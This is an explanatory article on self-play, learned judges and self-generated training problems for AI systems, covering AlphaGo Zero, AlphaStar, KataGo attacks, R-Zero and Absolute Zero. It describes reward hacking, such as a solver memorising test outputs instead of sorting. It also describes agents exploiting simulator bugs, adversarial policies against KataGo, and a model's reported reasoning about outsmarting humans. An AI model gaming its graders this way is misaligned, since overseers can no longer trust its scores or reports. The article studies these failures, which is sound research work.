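# AI systems that train and grade one another: self-play, learned judges and simulated peer review

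## What it means for AI systems to train and grade each other

In several branches of artificial intelligence, one AI system now sets exercises for another, marks its answers or competes against it, and developers use the results to improve one or both. People used to do most of this work for language models, the programs behind chatbots. They wrote the exercises and sample answers, and judged which of two replies was better. A machine can do any of these jobs, but the means of checking its work vary widely. When a program learns chess by playing itself, the rules of chess determine who won, but no similar rules determine whether a language model has correctly judged another model's research paper.

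Researchers often call these systems agents. An agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that takes actions or produces work to achieve a goal.

### Task, attempt, mark, change

The process is a loop of four steps: setting a task, attempting it, marking the attempt, and using the mark to change something before the next round. For example, a person or a model might ask for a short program that puts a list of names in alphabetical order. A model then writes the program. The mark can come from running the program on twenty lists and counting how many come out right, or from a second model that reads the code and gives it a score, such as seven out of ten.

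A model that sets problems is called a challenger (or, in some papers, a proposer or questioner), and the model that answers them is the solver. A judge scores or compares the work of other models. A judge of papers is usually called a reviewer, and a judge of proofs is usually called a verifier. One model can fill several of these roles at once, with different instructions for each.

The effect of a mark matters as much as who gives it. A mark may change the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. This is training in the strict sense. The mark may instead change only the model's instructions, as when a person or another model adds a line such as "check what happens with an empty list". Or it may only be used to select among the model's outputs. If a solver writes ten programs and the judge keeps the best, the solver hasn't changed,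 and the next ten programs it writes will be no better on average.

All of these changes can be called "self-improvement", so it helps to ask which one a given system makes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, distinguish systems by whether the model's weights change. They argue that gains from better tools and self-correction routines around a model are specific to that set-up and do not carry over with the model to new tasks. But a developer can easily turn selection into training by collecting the winning programs and training the solver on them.

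Developers build such loops mainly because human labels are expensive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists human feedback, expert annotation and worked reasoning steps among the scarce resources that now limit training. Human judges may also fail to keep up, since a person cannot reliably grade a proof or program she cannot follow. The worry is that if no person sets or checks the work, a grading error can pass into the next model unnoticed.

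### How a mark changes the weights

Reinforcement learning is the usual method. The model attempts a task and receives a number, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make whatever led to a high reward more likely and whatever led to a low reward less likely, and the model tries again. Nobody has to supply a correct answer for the model to copy. The reward can come from a fixed rule, such as a check that the final figure in a sum is right, and researchers call such rewards verifiable. The reward can also come from another model.

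Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO samples several answers to one task, reinforces those that score above the group's mean, and makes those below it less likely.

The strength of the push on answer $i$, its advantage, is the distance of its reward $r_i$ from the mean, measured in standard deviations of the group:

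$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are right and earn 1, and the other six are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) makes the general point that the learning signal vanishes when the sampled answers are too alike. A useful challenger therefore has to find problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

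The formula also shows which faults in a judge matter. A judge that marks every answer two points too high does no harm, because the mean rises by the same two points, but one that gives two extra points only to long answers will train the model to write long answers.

GRPO also has a practical advantage over proximal policy optimisation, the older method it modifies. The older method needs another model, typically about as large as the one being trained, to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. Both methods usually add a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts from a reference copy, which limits how far a faulty reward can change the model.

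### How comparisons become scores

Often there is no number to start from, only a verdict that one piece of work beats another. Readers who would struggle to give an essay 71 out of 100 can usually say which of two essays they prefer. To turn many such verdicts into scores, researchers use a formula that, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts, Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength $\pi$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

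$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A competitor of strength 3 thus beats one of strength 1 three times in four. In practice nobody knows the strengths beforehand, so a computer looks for the values that would have made the observed results most probable. Shared opponents make it possible to compare two models that never competed against each other.

The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, expresses the same idea on a more familiar scale. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

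$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Substituting $10^{R/400}$ for $\pi$ in the Bradley-Terry formula gives this one. For a player rated 1700 against a player rated 1400, the exponent is (1400 − 1700)/400, or −0.75. Ten to the power −0.75 is about 0.178, and 1 divided by 1.178 is about 0.85, so the stronger player should score about 85%. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, lists the same .85 in its rating regulations for any gap from 291 to 302 points. Because a draw counts as half a win, the 85% is a share of the points, which equals the share of games won only if there are no draws.

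After each game the rating moves according to how far the result departed from the forecast:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ scales the rating change. With $K = 20$, which FIDE uses for most established adult players rated below 2400, the 1700-rated player gains 3 points for a win and drops 17 for a loss.

The Elo method suits AI models less well than chess players. Elo updates ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. That makes sense for a chess player, because last month's results are a better guide to present form than those from ten years ago. But as Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Elo Uncovered*, a finished model does not change between contests, so the order of its matches carries no information about its skill. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once removes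 the dependence on order. Leaderboards now commonly do this, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes the usual last step, converting the fitted strengths to the Elo scale. An "Elo" rating in a paper on language models may therefore have been calculated without Elo's own update rule.

Both methods also assume that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. If three models always beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, they would end with equal ratings, and the formula would give even odds for every pairing even though each result is certain.

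The more serious limit for systems that grade themselves is that only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave every forecast the same. If all the models in a pool got worse but still beat one another as often as before, their ratings would not change. And where a judge decides the contests, the rating measures how often that judge preferred a model's work, which may not match how often the work was better.

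The same formula is also used in training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model that tends to give higher numbers to the preferred answers. The chance that people prefer one answer to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with $e^{r}$ in place of strength for an answer with reward $r$. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. Letting a model make the comparisons instead of people is a small further step.

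A reward model can go out of date because it learned from the answers of an earlier, weaker model. Shao and colleagues warn that it may no longer be good enough once the model in training has improved. They therefore keep training the reward model on fresh answers, with a tenth of the older data mixed in. When two models, or a model and its judge, improve in response to each other like this, researchers call it co-evolution.

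### Ground truth and reward hacking

Ground truth here means a standard of correctness that does not come from the models in the loop, such as the rules of a game, the tests that a program has to pass, or labels from people. The models cannot change this standard by agreeing with one another, just as two friends who agree that the last train leaves at 11:40 are both wrong if it leaves at 11:25. The standard can be imperfect, since people mislabel things and twenty tests cannot cover every input a program might receive.

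Reward hacking means raising the score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. A child who earns a coin for every book she finishes may switch to very thin books, which raises the count without improving her reading. In the example of the sorting program, a solver could store the correct output for each of the twenty test lists and sort nothing. It would get full marks even though the test is independent of every model, so ground truth does not by itself prevent reward hacking. When the judge is itself a model, a solver can also raise its score through features the judge happens to reward, such as a confident tone or a certain length. None of this requires an intent to cheat, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why.

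In a closed loop, the participating models produce all the tasks, answers and grades. Yu and colleagues describe several ways to build such a loop or come close to one. A single model can act as both generator and evaluator. Two models can work as a pair, such as a proposer and a solver, or a generator and a critic that tries to catch its errors. Larger groups can divide the work among specialised roles. When no outside answer exists, the reward has to come from the models themselves, for example from how confident a model is or how well its answers agree. Yu and colleagues describe such signals as noisy and open to reward hacking. Most of the methods they cover still work on mathematics and computer code, where an outside check is at least possible.

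### What a closed loop could teach

In self-play, a model trains with or against itself, an earlier version of itself or another model in training. Liu and colleagues take a fairly strict view of what new things models can learn this way when the models set and grade every task. They argue that self-play cannot pose challenges beyond the model's own knowledge without outside material, and that it tends to amplify the model's errors. They therefore supply their system with documents from a large body of text.

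Much depends on what "contain" means. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has, in a sense, all the information needed to find the best move in any position, but almost nobody can find it. Working out the consequences of known information can therefore produce real skill without any new facts. But a model that has never encountered the figure for last year's rainfall in Lisbon cannot obtain it by practising against itself.

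Many problems fall between these, and a model solves them only sometimes. Yu and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to treat them. One camp holds that a language model already has most of the knowledge it needs after its initial training on text, and that its errors come mainly from uncertainty when answering, so training should make it more confident. The other replies that increasing confidence alone makes the model settle too early on a few approaches, and that training should reward it for trying unfamiliar ones.

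Some systems have a model answer a question many times, treat the majority's answer as correct, and train the model towards it. If the model gets a yes-or-no question right in 60% of its attempts, the majority of 25 independent attempts will be right about 85% of the time, so this training will usually improve the model. If it gets the question right in only 40% of its attempts, the majority will be right about 15% of the time, and the training will usually make the model more consistent in its mistake. In both cases the model's answers increasingly agree, and the training loop can measure only that agreement. Distinguishing the two cases requires an answer from outside the loop, such as the result that the rules of a board game determine at the end of every match.

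## Programs that learn games by playing themselves

Because the rules of a game determine who wins, a program can practise against itself millions of times without human supervision. Go became the best-known test of this idea. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The first versions of AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, began by imitating human games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) then announced a successor that used no human games.

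### How AlphaGo Zero learns

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its single neural network takes in the board position and the recent moves and produces two outputs. The first is a probability, $p$, for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at what to play. The second is a number, $v$, which forecasts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

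The program then improves on the first guess by looking ahead. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, and each one follows a single line of play from the current position. At every step of a simulation, the program picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average forecast from earlier simulations that tried this move in position $s$, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how widely the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. After 100 passes through a position, a move with probability 0.2 and nine tries gets a bonus of $0.2\,c_{\text{puct}}$, while a move with probability 0.05 and no tries gets $0.5\,c_{\text{puct}}$. When a simulation reaches a new position,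 the network forecasts the result, and the program uses that forecast to update $Q$ for every move along the path.

Moves that keep looking good get the most visits. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability. These new probabilities, written $\pi$ (unrelated to the strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula), usually favour much stronger moves than the network's initial probabilities do.

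In a self-play game, the same network plays both colours in this way. For the first 30 moves, the program chooses each move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited it, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most-visited move. The rules then determine the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. To save time, the program resigns games that its search considers lost, so some results depend on its own evaluation. The developers therefore had it play a tenth of the games to the end, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games it could have won.

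Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. For a forecast of 0.6, the term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, if the player lost and 0.16 if the player won. The second term pulls the first guess towards the search result. If 70% of the visits went to a move the network had given a probability of 10%, training raises that probability. The last term penalizes large weights.

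The next search therefore starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which the network again learns to predict. But the program still produces $\pi$ itself, through a search that uses the same network's forecasts. Only $z$, the result of the game, is determined by the rules of Go.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's specialised chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but had started from human games. That gap predicts that AlphaGo Zero would take about 87% of the points, and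 it won 89 games of a 100-game match against Master. Without look-ahead, the network's rating was only 3,055.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

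### Why self-play can go round in circles

AlphaGo Zero improved steadily, but self-play does not guarantee this. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. If an agent mostly plays rock, a new version that trains against it will learn to play paper, the next will learn scissors, and the one after that will return to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so the agent seems to improve constantly even though it is cycling through the same three strategies.

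One remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its earlier versions in equal proportion. In rock-paper-scissors, once those versions have played each move equally often overall, no move has an advantage against them. The mixture is then a Nash equilibrium, which in this game means a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In theory, fictitious self-play reaches such an equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

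DeepMind found that this was not enough for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. An agent has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and armies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe their solution, a league of agents with different jobs, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The agents all first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. They then trained by reinforcement learning, and DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of them to the league as future opponents.

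| Agent | Number | Opponents | After adding a copy to the league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past exploiters and players it can no longer beat (15%) | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or often their past versions while it is still losing badly | Starts again from the imitation stage |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | Starts again from the imitation stage a quarter of the time |

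A main agent has to beat every opponent in the league, while an exploiter only has to find a weakness, using a strategy that may be useless against other opponents. Frozen copies of the exploiter stay in the league, so a main agent loses games if it forgets how to beat them.

The league also changes how often an agent meets each past player. In fictitious self-play, agent $A$ would waste most of its games on opponents it already beats. The league instead picks opponent $B$ with probability

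$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^k$$

where $k$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With $k = 2$, an opponent that $A$ beats half the time is 25 times as likely to come up as one that it beats 90% of the time. An opponent that $A$ always beats never comes up.

Training took 44 days and created almost 900 players. The final agents, together called AlphaStar, played anonymously on the game's official server and rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Imitation explains part of this result, since the agents already rated above 84% of human players before they entered the league.

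The league also seems to have prevented cycling. Vinyals and colleagues calculated which mixture of the league's players would be hardest to exploit, and it consisted mostly of recent ones. In a smaller experiment, agents trained by plain self-play had high Elo ratings but were more prone to lose to some of their own past versions, which a rating based on average results can hide.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on the server did not measure how well AlphaStar would resist opponents who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot weaknesses.

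The method also required a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to build a similar league, with one main agent and four exploiters, that generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later made the exploiters much better at finding weaknesses by giving each a particular goal.

### Hide-and-seek and the flaws in a simulated world

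Competition can also lead agents to learn skills that nobody directly rewarded. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each moment when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. No agent received a reward for touching a box or a ramp.

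The strategies appeared in this order:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make shelters.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls of the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and "surfed" it to the shelter.
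6. Hiders locked every box before building their shelter.

Each strategy defeated the one before it, so the agents in effect set each other new problems. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth step to be the last.

Box surfing worked because of a flaw in the simulated physics. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, even when it was not standing on the ground, so if it held the box it stood on, the box moved with it. Some hiders ran out of the play area, using a box for protection. According to Packt Hub, hiders also used the contact physics to remove ramps from the game, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at the right angle into a ramp beside a wall. OpenAI noted that agents quite often find such unintended uses of an environment.

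The simulator determined which agents could see each other, and its rules were the only ones that counted, so a seeker that surfed to a shelter won fairly. Go is defined entirely by its written rules, but when a simulation is meant to resemble the physical world, errors in the program become part of the ground truth, and the agents learn to use them like any other feature of the environment.

Baker and colleagues also gave the agents five new tasks in the same simulated world. On three of them, agents that had first played hide-and-seek learned slightly faster and ended with slightly higher scores than agents that started from scratch or had trained by exploring unfamiliar situations. On a task that required building a shelter, the hide-and-seek players learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though they had built shelters over millions of games. The skill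 apparently depended so much on the original game that the agents could not easily use it elsewhere.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo learns by much the same method as AlphaGo Zero. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. Their training method was similar to KataGo's own, except that the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could feed any position to that network but could not read its weights.

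Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It exploited the scoring rules by leading KataGo to pass too early, passing in turn, and winning on a technical count of territory. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

Researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program, and a second adversary found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

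| KataGo's look-ahead, in positions per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None (repaired version) | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 (repaired version) | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 4,096 (original version) | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million (original version) | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million (original version) | 72% of 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining more positions helps, but it isn't a practical defence because examining 10 million takes over an hour per move on good home equipment.

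The adversary plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. An Elo rating cannot represent such a cycle. Wang and colleagues cite an argument that these cycles should become rarer in games like Go as players improve, but their result is evidence against it.

The adversary had advantages that a player normally lacks, including an opponent that did not change and access to that opponent's network. But a human could use the trick without these advantages. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used the trick against several other strong Go programs. KataGo had been public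 since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

In December 2022, the KataGo project began its own defence by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against a new version that looked at only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. Using a variation of the trick, it won 47% of 400 games against the new version at 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. This retraining needed more computation for each gain in win rate than the original attack had, so they think much more defensive training could plausibly make exploiting KataGo require too much computation. Other researchers have changed the network instead. *ResTNet*, cited in *Can Go AIs be adversarially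 robust?* (2024), proposes a defence based on the transformer, the design behind most language models.

KataGo's weakness probably came from its choice of training opponents. Scoring errors can't explain it, because the rules gave the correct result for every training game. In self-play, a program mostly sees positions that its own style of play leads to. If no copy of the program can attack a ring of stones effectively, misjudging the ring rarely loses a game, so training does little to correct the mistake. A tournament among the copies would not reveal it either. Finding such mistakes requires an opponent trained for that purpose, like the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a varied population of agents, as AlphaStar did, may make programs more robust, though at a higher cost.

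### From simple games to mathematics

More recently, researchers have used self-play to train language models, hoping that the skills will carry over to other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three text-based games: noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), Kuhn poker, which is played with a three-card deck, and a simple negotiation game. All three are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The same model plays both sides, with instructions that specify which player it is. At each turn it writes its reasoning and then a move, and a program that applies the rules updates the game. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, while both receive 0 for a draw.

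Training makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely. But the two sides may not have equal chances, since the first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average $b$ of the reward $R$ for each game $G$ and each player position $p$, and measures results against that average:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha) R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

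The constant $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win by the first counts for 0.6 and a win by the second for 1.4. When Liu and colleagues left out this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. The text it wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and the model's score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

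They tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics and the other two in science and general knowledge. As a control, they trained other copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
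| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play produced a higher average score than imitation for every model, although the Llama model did better on two of the mathematics tests after imitation. The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained the most, at 8 to 10.5 points. The Llama model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2 points, and the DeepSeek model, whose earlier training concentrated on reasoning, gained 1.4. Training on poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, so the two other games added only about one point.

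These results have two possible explanations. The games may teach new ways of reasoning, or they may mainly train a base model to make fuller use of abilities it already has, which other training would also have brought out. The more fully trained models gained less, which is some evidence for the second explanation. It is not conclusive, because those models may also have had less left to learn from such simple games.

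A second set of controls replaced self-play with fixed opponents. Against an opponent that moved at random, training collapsed, which suggests that not just any reward would have produced the gains. Against fixed language models from Mistral and Google, the model improved at first and then levelled off. Its win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from zero to 62.5%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit one opponent. In self-play, the win rate against a slightly earlier copy stayed between 50% and 53%. They take this as a sign that the opponent improved along with the model, but two copies that had both stopped improving would also split their games evenly, so the benchmark scores are better evidence that learning continued.

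To find out what carried over from the games to mathematics, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another language model, look for reasoning patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematical solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculations of expected value, the average payoff of a choice, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The comparison cannot prove that the model learned these patterns in the games, and it relies on GPT-4.1 to recognise them correctly.

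Liu and colleagues also tested the models on games they had not trained on, including Pig Dice. Models trained on a single game won between 97.6% and 98.8% of their Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. When these models played one another, the one trained on poker won 91.7% of its games and the one trained on negotiation won 1.1%.

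## Models that set each other problems

People chose the three games that SPIRAL's models played, and the rules of each game determined the winner. In other work, a challenger model writes problems for a solver model, which could give the solver endless practice at the right difficulty. But these problems come without an answer key, so training needs another way to grade the solver's answers.

### How R-Zero works

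*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO to train two copies of one language model, a challenger and a solver, in turns. The challenger writes mathematics problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct.

If $p$ is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the challenger's reward is

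$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The challenger receives the highest possible reward, 1, when five of the solver's ten answers agree and $p$ is 0.5. The reward falls to 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.2, when nine agree, and to zero when all ten agree.

A challenger could collect this reward by writing one good problem again and again. To prevent that, Huang and colleagues group similarly worded problems in each batch and subtract each group's share of the batch from the reward for every problem in it. If a tenth of the batch consists of near-copies of one another, each loses 0.1.

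After a few training steps, the challenger stops learning and writes 8,000 problems. The solver answers each one ten times, and the system keeps only the problems on which three to seven answers agree. It drops problems with more agreement because they are too easy to teach much, and those with less because they are often unclear or have unreliable labels. The solver then trains on the problems that are left, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other, and the next round begins with the improved solver.

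The project page for *R-Zero* gives these average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, for models with about 4 billion and 8 billion weights:

| Stage | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| Trained on problems from an untrained challenger | 44.36 | 51.87 |
| After round 1 | 48.06 | 53.39 |
| After round 2 | 48.44 | 53.84 |
| After round 3 | 49.07 | 54.69 |

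Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the later rounds added less than a point each. Some averages in the published paper differ from those given here by as much as a point. Two models from another family, OctoThinker, gained 2.7 and 2.1 points.

Every training problem was mathematical, but scores on three broader tests also rose. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 7.54 points for the 4B model, which matches the rise in average score from 27.10 to 34.64 on the project page. That average includes the mathematics score and uses a score of 37.38 for the untrained model on MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects. The paper's table leaves out mathematics and lists the untrained model's MMLU-Pro score as 50.58. The gain calculated from that table is 4.81 points.

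### Harder problems, worse labels

After each round, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, answer 200 of the challenger's problems. They treated its answers as correct, and by that measure 79% of the majority labels were right after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The problems had become harder, since the solver from round 1 got 59% of the first set right but only 47% of the third.

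The reward contributes to this decline. It trains the challenger to write problems that split the solver's answers, and a split vote is weak evidence of the correct answer. Suppose five of ten answers agree on a wrong number, which becomes the label. The ten rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO gives each of the five an advantage of +1 and every other answer −1, including any that are correct. By the third round, more than a third of the labels were wrong and could train the solver towards wrong answers.

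Majority labels were still more accurate than single answers. On the third set, 63% of the labels were right, while no version of the solver got more than 50.5% right. This helps explain how a model can learn from its own votes, at least for a while.

In a fourth round, the 4B model's mathematics score fell from 49.07 to 46.52. A 0.6B model had peaked after the first round, and a 1.7B model after the second. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models can delay the decline but do not avoid it.

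Majority voting also needs answers that can match, such as numerical solutions to an equation. It doesn't work for short stories, because every story will be different. *J-Zero* (2026) offers a way to handle tasks with no single right answer by adding a trained judge to the challenger and solver.

### Letting a computer run the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid voting by using problems about computer programs. One model plays both challenger and solver. As challenger, it writes a short program in the language Python and an input for it. Python then runs the program and produces the correct output, whether or not the model could have worked it out. This provides three kinds of problem:

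- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given a description and some examples of inputs and outputs, write the program. Python also tests it on examples that the solver has not seen.

The system runs each proposed program twice in Python and rejects it if it crashes or gives different outputs. Training began with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

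If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that the solver gets right, the challenger earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem earns 0.875 if the solver gets it right once in eight attempts, and 0.5 if the solver succeeds half the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on programming and mathematics benchmarks written by people. The average scores were:

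| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

Although the models practised only on programs, they improved most in mathematics. The 7B Coder model, which had extra training on code before the experiment, raised its score from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in programming.

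The same model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. But that comparison model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and scored 48.6, while Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same start. Among models that started from the Coder version, the best one trained on human-selected problems scored only 44.3. Self-made problems can therefore compete with human-selected ones, but which does better depends on the starting model.

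Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model, while reasoning about a task, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment", say they saw several instances of worrying reasoning, and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. A sentence like this is weak evidence about what the model would do. It does point to a gap in the marking, though, because Python checks only whether the final answer is correct, not the reasoning that led to it.

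### Planting bugs in real software

Python can check any program the model writes, but it supplies no new subject matter. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that a person learning from a Python interpreter alone could master every detail of the language but would not learn what programmers have worked out in building real software.

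Their system therefore gives a model real software projects to practise on. One model plays two roles:

1. In the first role, the model explores a project, finds out how to run its tests, and changes the code so that some of them fail. It then removes or weakens tests to hide the bug.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the change and fail after it. They also undo the change in one file at a time, and reject the bug unless each reversal makes at least one failing test pass.
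3. In the second role, the model receives the broken project together with the tests that it had removed or weakened, which specify what the code should do.
4. The system restores the original test files and runs them on the repaired project. The solver earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

The system also deletes the project's change history, because a solver could find the original code there and copy it. When a repair fails, the resulting code can become a new, more complicated bug for the solver to fix.

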